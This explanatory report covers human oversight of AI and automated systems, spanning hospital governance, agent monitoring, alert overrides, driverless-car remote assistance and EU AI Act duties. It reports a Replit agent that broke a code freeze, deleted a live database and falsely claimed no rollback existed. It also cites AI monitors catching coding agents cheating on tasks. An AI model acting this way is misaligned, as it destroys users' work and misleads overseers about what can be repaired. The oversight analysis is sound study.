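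In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance on responsible use of AI. It calls for ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events and clear governance inside the hospital. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) groups the guidance with other frameworks that turn general principles into oversight committees, readiness assessments and incident reports. The guidance is voluntary. The national survey dates from 2024, so it can't show whether hospitals changed their practice in response.

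### Who does what with a warning

A hospital that accepts such guidance still has to divide the work. Gaube and colleagues' three layers of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance) help because a warning often starts in one layer and needs a response from another. They describe the same cycle in each layer: overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then watch what the intervention has changed.

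Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and its X-ray model begins to miss small areas of pneumonia on the new images.

1. A radiologist notices a missed case, corrects the report and flags the error. She has protected one patient but doesn't know about the scanner.
2. The clinical safety officer, who works in the systemic layer, sees several similar flags. She compares the results from the two scanners and finds that most of the misses come from the new one.
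3. The hospital's radiology governance committee restricts the model to images from the old scanner and reports the fault to the vendor.
4. A compliance officer checks that the vendor meets its contractual duty to correct the model. After the correction, the safety officer checks the new scanner's results again before the committee lifts the restriction.

The plan can break down at any step. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the right information exists, that the overseer notices it and that she interprets it correctly. If the records don't show which scanner took each image, the safety officer lacks the information. If they show it on the ninth page of a monthly report, she may not notice it. If she notices it but blames a bad pneumonia season, she has misinterpreted it. She also needs the authority and a practical way to act. Restricting the model is easy while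 the old scanner is still in use, but much harder after the hospital has sold it.

Hospitals have adopted part of this arrangement. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. A dedicated committee was the most common, at 66%, followed by heads of departments, at 60%. They compare this with banking, where frontline staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison works only if each group has a separate job. If four groups share one job, each may wait for another to act, a danger Gaube and colleagues also found with the two overseers of a hiring system.

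### From server dashboards to agents' logs

Engineers monitored whole systems long before hospitals bought AI. A company that runs a website can't inspect every page it sends, so it tracks measures of the service's behaviour and alerts an engineer when one passes a limit. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) popularised four such measures: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail and how close the system is to capacity.

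These dashboards can show no problems while a machine learning model gives bad answers. If a shop's recommendation model starts to suggest winter coats in July, it still responds quickly and returns no error. Companies therefore began to monitor the data and predictions too. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Eric Breck and colleagues at Google proposed 28 checks for machine learning systems, seven of them about monitoring. These include checking whether the model receives data in the same form as during training, whether it has become stale, and whether the quality of its predictions has dropped on recent data.

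An AI agent is harder to monitor because it makes a sequence of decisions. Each command may succeed and each file may look normal even though the agent has misunderstood the task. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue for a record that runs from the original data through the agent's decision to the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. An engineer could then trace a wrong payment back to the false document that caused it.

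Such records quickly become too long for people to read, so companies have a second AI model read them, score each session for signs of trouble and refer the most suspicious sessions to a person. This monitor resembles the automated approver in Claude Code, but the approver allows or blocks an action before it happens. A monitor can consider a whole session and detect a pattern that no single action reveals, though it may finish only after the damage is done.

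OpenAI and Anthropic have both described using AI models to monitor their own agents, with staff investigating the cases the models flag. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a monitoring model caught much more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from Claude Code's approver so that they can't sway it, but a monitor can use them as evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Companies have an interest in presenting their monitoring as effective, so outside tests on sessions known to be bad would be stronger evidence than the companies' own accounts.

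Even when a monitor refers only suspicious cases to people, the volume can still be a problem. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, ten of which are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, staff receive about 1,009 cases a day, more than 99% of them false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 84 hours. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 109 cases and nine hours. Reviewers would still see about 11 harmless cases for every harmful one, and could easily start clearing cases out of habit.

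Staff will never see the tenth harmful session, which the monitor missed, unless they also read some of the sessions it passed. A random sample of 100 sessions would almost certainly not include it, because only about one session in 100,000 is like it. Planted test cases give a better estimate of what the monitor misses, as long as the cases resemble real failures.

### How many agents one person can watch

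Researchers who study the control of several robots at once have a simple formula for the limit on one person's attention. Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and colleagues set it out in 2005, and it applies equally well to software agents:

number of agents = unattended time / attention time + 1

Suppose each agent can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. While one agent works, the person has time to serve nine others, so she can manage ten in all. Doubling the unattended time to 90 minutes would raise the limit to 19.

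Ten agents is the most she can handle, and it leaves her no spare time. She spends five minutes on each agent in turn, and the first needs her again just as she finishes with the tenth. She also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. If that adds three minutes per agent, the limit drops from ten to six. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who usually runs three or four agents at once, stays below both limits.

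Real agents sometimes need attention at the same time. If the working and attention times vary randomly around the same averages (following the exponential distribution often assumed in queueing theory), an agent in a group of ten waits about ten minutes on average for the person to become free. The person is still idle about a sixth of the time, because the requests come in clusters. With five agents, the average wait is under three minutes. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell made a similar point about drones in 2008, arguing that the original formula overstates what a person can handle because it leaves out waiting time.

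The formula fails most badly when one fault affects every agent. If a shared database goes down and all ten agents ask for help at once, the person reaches the last one after 45 minutes, and the average wait is 22.5 minutes. If each agent needs help within ten minutes to avoid harm, she can reach only three in time. Hiring enough people for the average number of requests will not prevent these delays.

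Waymo's driverless taxis had a version of this problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled many traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The staff could have answered these requests promptly on an ordinary day, but Waymo said that the outage caused a spike in them and that the resulting delays added to the congestion.

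The harm depends on what an agent does while it waits. A coding agent that pauses with its files intact delays its owner's work, but a car that pauses at a junction blocks the road, and an agent that carries on may do more damage every minute. Software can make a rush of alarms easier to handle by grouping those that seem to have the same cause, so that the person sees one database failure instead of ten stuck agents. But if one of the ten has stopped for a different reason, the person may not notice until the database is fixed.

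## Override: rejecting, taking over, stopping and undoing

A person who answers a stuck agent's request for help, or notices a machine going wrong, can override it in four ways: by rejecting its advice, taking over the task, stopping the system, or undoing what it has already done. Each requires something different of her.

| Act | What she must notice | How long she has | What she inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
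| Disregarding advice | The advice is wrong in this case | Usually until she decides, since nothing happens before then | The situation as it was |
| Taking control | The machine is about to fail | Often a few seconds | A task in motion, such as a car at speed |
| Halting | Something is wrong, even if she can't tell what | Until the harm is done | A stopped system, perhaps in a bad place |
| Reversing | Harm has occurred, and when it began | As long as a good earlier copy survives | An earlier state, without the work done since |

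Taking over is the hardest form of override, because a person has to spot the problem early, act fast and continue a task they were not doing. Engineers have tried to design data centres, driverless cars and software so that people rarely need to take over.

### Why doctors dismiss most alerts

Hospital software interrupts doctors with alerts about drug interactions, allergies and patients who may be getting worse. Many alerts follow fixed rules rather than patterns learned from data, but they provide plenty of evidence of how doctors treat a machine's warnings. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites a study in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

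The same review describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four that mattered. A doctor who correctly dismissed the other 44 would have the same 92% override rate as one who dismissed 44 at random and would most likely miss all four. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign kept the useful ones, about one alert in three would now matter instead of one in 12.

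Dismissing an alert is sensible when the alert is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds doctors to check a new patient's home medicines, but also fires if the doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it. Another, meant for staff admitting patients, fires when an outpatient clinician opens the record.

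*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing alerts can become a habit, so that doctors click past the rare alert that could prevent harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, cites a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study can't show that the alerts caused this, because wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients and busier nurses.

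An overall rate can also hide very different responses. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, published in August 2026, reports how often alerts at one hospital led to a prescription being intercepted. The last row of the table is the total of the other three.

| Level of alert | Alerts | Share that led to interception |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
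| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| All | 123,914 | 33.0% |

Prescribers ignored two thirds of the hospital's warnings overall, as the last row shows, but they ignored nearly all the reminders and hardly any of the mandatory alerts. This doesn't establish that they were judging well, because they may have been responding to the label more than the content. The hospital had downgraded alerts about doubtful reasons for prescribing to reminders, which made those prescriptions more likely to go through.

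*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, advises managers to track not only the override rate but also how quickly staff respond, what reasons they give and what happens to patients afterwards. A nurse who dismisses a long warning in half a second probably hasn't read it, but she probably has if she takes 20 seconds and records that the patient has taken the drug safely for years.

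Some developers have proposed using machine learning to hide alerts based on how each prescriber has responded to past ones. This could spare doctors many irrelevant alerts, but a program that learns from a doctor's careless dismissals would hide the warnings she most needs. The July review notes that only single-site studies have shown such remedies to be feasible.

### What the TREWS studies measured

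The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine learning system from Johns Hopkins University that predicts sepsis. To respond to an alert, clinicians opened a page in the patient's record and entered an evaluation. Studies of TREWS published in 2022 could therefore distinguish alerts that someone had considered and rejected from alerts that nobody had answered.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises two years of data from five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

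By a crude count, then, clinicians rejected 62% of the TREWS alerts they looked at. Yet TREWS performed well by the standards of the field. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, while criteria similar to those in an earlier alert system had been right for fewer than 20% of the patients they flagged at other hospitals. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2023. Acknowledging an alert may require less than a TREWS evaluation, which would make the contrast even greater.

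That article, from October 2026, gives another reason doctors may have ignored Epic's alerts. The model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they already suspect infection. Much of what the model had learned was the doctors' own suspicion, so a doctor would lose nothing by dismissing an alert because it told her what she already thought.

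The developers of TREWS consulted clinicians and, at their request, had the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before raising an alert. This probably made the alerts more credible but somewhat later.

The best-known TREWS result comes from a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 encounters. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The researchers followed ordinary care and did not assign patients at random to a fast or slow response, so *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, from 2025, correctly describes it as a cohort study. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, nevertheless presents the result as evidence that the alerts improved outcomes, and the October 2026 article calls the study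 a trial.

The doctors' behaviour decided which group a patient fell into, and that alone can produce a gap in death rates. Suppose 500 patients have clear symptoms and 500 have confusing ones, and that 10% of the clear cases and 20% of the confusing ones die, however quickly doctors answer the alert. Doctors answer promptly for 80% of the clear cases and 50% of the confusing ones.

| | Clear symptoms | Confusing symptoms | All patients |
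|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answer | 40 of 400 die | 50 of 250 die | 90 of 650 die (13.8%) |
| Late or no answer | 10 of 100 die | 50 of 250 die | 60 of 350 die (17.1%) |

The difference is 3.3 points, even though prompt answers save no one in this example. As in the Polish colonoscopy study, adjusting for recorded differences may not remove the bias. If doctors instead answer fastest for the patients who look sickest, the bias will run the other way and the comparison will understate the benefit.

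A hospital can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the alerts. The 2025 sepsis review describes a trial in Thailand that did this with groups of patients. About 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though it comes from only one hospital. The evidence on deaths is broader but weaker. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, an analysis from 2024, pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. But hospitals that install alerts may also train staff and speed up tests, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference.

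### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Following a machine's advice can take more work than dismissing it, because the operator has to carry it out. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and applied it themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that applying its advice took too much effort and supervision.

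By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly:

1. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence or that break the operators' safety limits, then selects those that use the least energy.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

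Google's operators can end AI control at any time, and it ends automatically if the AI breaks a safety limit. In either case, control passes smoothly to fixed rules like those used in ordinary industrial automation. Bainbridge worried about operators who suddenly have to run a plant by hand after months of only watching it. Google's operators take over a plant that is already running on familiar rules, so they have time to work out what went wrong.

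This caution limited the savings, because Google kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used. Even so, the energy saving grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, measured against past performance. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the limits as the technology matured. The operators had moved from judging each action to setting limits in advance, as developers later did with coding agents.

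Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators took back control, or whether they could tell a poor action from a good one. One operator was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water. An operator who is surprised by a good decision may also struggle to recognise a bad one that stays within the limits. The fallback rules also need upkeep, because they could become unsuitable if the plant gains new equipment while the AI is in charge.

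DeepMind and Google later tried the approach outside Google's own buildings. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported that live experiments with the building controls company Trane had cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. They described keeping the system within its constraints as one of the difficulties.

### The safety driver in Tempe

A person has less time to override a self-driving car than a cooling system, because cooling changes slowly and a car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

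| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, so that an attentive driver would now see her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Judges a collision imminent and holds back emergency braking for one second, with no alarm | Still looking down |
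| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently | Has not yet acted |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies.

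The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from that speed, so an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for a full stop. Braking then could have reduced the force of the impact, but to prevent the crash the driver had to notice the danger before the software detected it.

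The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, leaving the driver to log events on a tablet as well. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars.

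Watching a show at work is much more than a lapse of attention, so the case is an imperfect example of what happens to a conscientious observer. But the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation that rarely fails, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left the Volvo's braking on and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also gradually removed the braking delay.

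### Remote staff for driverless cars

Cars with nobody at the wheel can't rely on such a takeover. Their operators employ remote staff instead, and in February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what those people do. Most described remote assistance, in which a person offers information or advice and the software does all the driving. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds to it. The table summarises five companies' replies.

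| Company | What remote staff can do | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise a truck that asks for help, for example at an unusual road closure | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Tesla | Advise the car, change its path or nudge it a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path | None, but a tool can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
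| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | None |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The limits are low partly because of the delay on the connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and six metres at 45 mph.

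According to Waymo's reply, about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. They do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a question, a person answers within seconds, and the car can reject the answer. Usually the car resolves the question by itself before the answer arrives.

This removes the hardest part of the safety driver's job, which was noticing the problem. But a car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't send a request for help. Uber's software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote assistant waiting for a request could not have prevented the crash. The driving software has to avoid collisions alone, and people mostly deal with the aftermath. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked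 without human help. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

A remote assistant can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an assistant in Michigan answered no. The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Several human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

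Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice, and it does for at least some kinds of advice. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. If the assistant identifies something that the car's software couldn't identify with confidence, the software has much less to check the answer against. The office also questions whether the assistant had a US driving licence, but that concern applies mainly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total.

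All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo says the number of requests is not very informative, since its cars resolve most of them without help. That is a fair objection to using the number by itself, but without any figures, outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on people. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

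### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

Stopping a car can be dangerous, even though it seems the safest kind of override, because the car can stop in the wrong place or start moving again. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the car stopped at first, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The car was trying to pull over, which is the standard safe response for a driverless car in trouble but here injured her further. Cruise later recalled its software because the car should have stayed where it was.

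California has since given people more ways to stop or move these cars. A remote operator must be able to immobilise a car, and emergency workers must have access to its manual controls. Officials can also order a company to clear an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require the company to direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Such an order overrides many cars at once, which no safety driver could do. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the state requires a special permit for remote drivers but not for remote assistants, who need an ordinary driving licence.

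The California DMV has also changed what it counts. Companies testing self-driving cars used to report every disengagement, meaning each time a test driver or the system itself ended automated driving. The DMV dropped these reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A careful test driver who takes over early adds to the count just as a dangerous failure does, so the number has the same weakness as the override rate for drug alerts. Companies must now report system failures that made a test driver take over, and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives it away. The report on a stuck car includes how many minutes it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

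### Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping a coding agent prevents further damage but repairs nothing. Software engineers have an advantage over drivers and doctors here, because they can often restore things to how they were. They rely on four practices, all older than AI agents:

- Version control keeps each saved version of the code, so a developer can restore a file that an agent has spoiled.
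- In a staged release, a new version goes to a few users first. If 1% of a million users receive a faulty version, the fault reaches 10,000 people before engineers stop the release.
- A rollback returns a running system to an earlier version.
- A backup is a separate copy of the data. If a company makes one every night, a deletion at five in the afternoon costs it a day's work.

Together these practices give a person much more time to catch a mistake. A developer at a permission prompt has to recognise a bad command before it runs, but if she can undo its effects, she may still be able to fix the problem the next morning.

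Errors can be undone only for a limited time. If a fault corrupts customer records unnoticed for six weeks and the company keeps its backups for 30 days, every remaining backup contains corrupted records. Restoring old data also erases any correct work people have done since. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, need a check beforehand or at least a delay in which someone can cancel them.

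In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose online service lets people create and run programs. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the app's live database, which held business contacts. When Lemkin asked about a rollback, the agent replied that none was possible and that it had destroyed every version of the database.

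That answer was false. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did so manually, while a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit did.

The damage could therefore be undone, but two other protections failed. The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in the system prevented the agent from breaking it. Lemkin also relied on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether he could repair it. Replit's guide already described a rollback that included database changes, as The Stack points out, but if he had believed the agent and started again, a working backup would not have helped him. The same guide warns that a rollback discards later edits and the conversation with the agent, so a user who wants to find out what went wrong needs to save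 that conversation first.

Vanlightly, an engineer, describes coming across a case similar to Replit's a few days later, in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases offers the strongest protection, because it can keep an agent away from live data even when nobody is watching. A better rollback system helps only if users notice the damage and know, without asking the agent, that they can undo it.

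## What laws and regulators require of the human

Replit chose its own remedies after its agent deleted Lemkin's database. But where a machine's mistake can injure a patient or keep someone from getting a loan, lawmakers increasingly decide what the people overseeing the machine must be able to do.

### Whether ethics came before law

Sharma and colleagues divide the recent history of human oversight into three periods: ethics (2016–2020), regulation (2021–2023) and operation (2023–2025). In the ethics period, groups such as the engineers' association IEEE published principles under which a person should review any important decision by an algorithm, but did not specify what that person needed to know or when to step in. Regulators then wrote rules, and hospitals and companies set up committees and procedures to apply them.

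The dates of the actual instruments fit this scheme only loosely.

| Date | Instrument | Binding? | Period by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, from May 2018 | Ethics |
| December 2016 | The US 21st Century Cures Act | Yes | Ethics |
| 2019 | Ethics guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI | No | Ethics |
| September 2022 | The FDA's first final guidance on decision-support software | No | Regulation |
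| June 2024 | The EU AI Act | Yes, but the main oversight duties start in December 2027 | Operation |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1120 | Yes, from January 2025 | Operation |
| September 2025 | The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals | No | Operation |

Two of the binding laws date from the first year of the supposed ethics period, and a 1995 EU directive had already restricted decisions that a computer made alone. Sharma and colleagues discuss the AI Act under 2021–2023, perhaps because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, but the EU adopted it only in 2024. The ethics period also hasn't ended everywhere. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, notes that most regulators' initiatives still consisted of ethics guidelines and recommendations when the EU chose binding rules.

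The review is right that the requirements have become more detailed. The 1995 and 2016 laws addressed whether a person took part in a decision. The AI Act also regulates what that person can see, understand and stop.

### What the provider must build

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems that serve certain listed purposes in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and would normally include a hospital's X-ray model. A coding agent that repairs a billing program would ordinarily belong to neither group, so these duties have little effect on the permission prompts and code reviews of most software teams.

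The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the first three paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

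The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column gives an example of each for a radiologist using an X-ray model.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that nobody tested the model on children |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that unmarked areas can look safer than they are |
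| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80" means an 80% chance of disease or only a high score |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She reports a fracture that the model missed |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She switches the model off and can still open the images |

The words "safe state" matter, as the Cruise car that stopped and then dragged a pedestrian showed.

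These clauses cover review, monitoring and override, but they don't require a person to approve each output. Software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist could therefore satisfy Article 14 in principle, if people can monitor it properly and stop it. The fifth paragraph makes an exception for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where two checks are judged disproportionate. Some of the most serious mistakes are likely to happen in these areas.

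Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer: power, knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Article 14 does most for power and knowledge. It does much less for self-control, because clause (b) requires only that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had AI training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal difficulties of this clause. A regulator can check whether a warning appears on the screen much more easily than whether the overseer resisted the bias. Article 14 does not address the overseer's intentions, so it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest of a reviewer whose employer gains when she agrees with the machine.

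### What the deployer must arrange

A well-designed stop button is useless if the person beside it has no time to look. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. It must also:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works
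- tell the provider and the authorities if the system may present a risk, and suspend its use
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them.

"Support" is the vaguest of these terms and may be the most important. Suppose a hospital appoints an experienced radiologist who can overrule the model, then schedules so many scans that she has 20 seconds for each. She has competence and authority, but she does not seem to have the necessary support. The hospital could reply that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Regulators or courts will have to decide the limits of that freedom.

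The minimum period for keeping logs is also short for some kinds of medicine. A cancer that a reader and a model both missed may not appear for a year or more, and by then the hospital could have deleted the record of the model's output. Article 26 requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which for screening should probably mean years.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that deployers will need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how staff escalate problems. Naming an overseer in a policy document would not provide this evidence.

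The Act's separate duty on training has become weaker. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), they must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The firm adds that the stricter rule on the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems still applies.

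### Why the duties have not started

The EU's high-risk rules were due to begin applying on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

The adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply and the national authorities that would enforce the rules. There is a reasonable case for the delay, because without standards a provider would have to guess what "effectively" overseen means. But as a result, no company has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet, as of December 2026.

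Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer, because the rules will not apply to a system already on the market before its deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company lawfully sells one unit of an X-ray model in July 2028, it can keep selling that model under the old rules for as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

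This exemption could give vendors a reason to leave an ageing machine learning model as it is. Vendors often improve a model by retraining it, but if that made a significant change, they would have to meet the AI Act's new duties. Medical device law applies whether or not they change the model.

Under the amendment, the AI Act's high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to industrial machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot's overseer may then have much the same protections, but nobody can confirm this until the Commission has written the requirements.

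### Article 22 and the nominal human

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

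Because of the word "solely", a bank might be tempted to pay a clerk to press "confirm" on every refusal and argue that a human had decided.

Europe's data protection authorities rejected this argument in guidelines revised in 2018. They wrote that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. Under that test, the decision is still solely automated even though the clerk confirms it. If she has reversed none of the last 5,000 refusals, that is evidence against the bank, though not proof, because the refusals might all have been correct.

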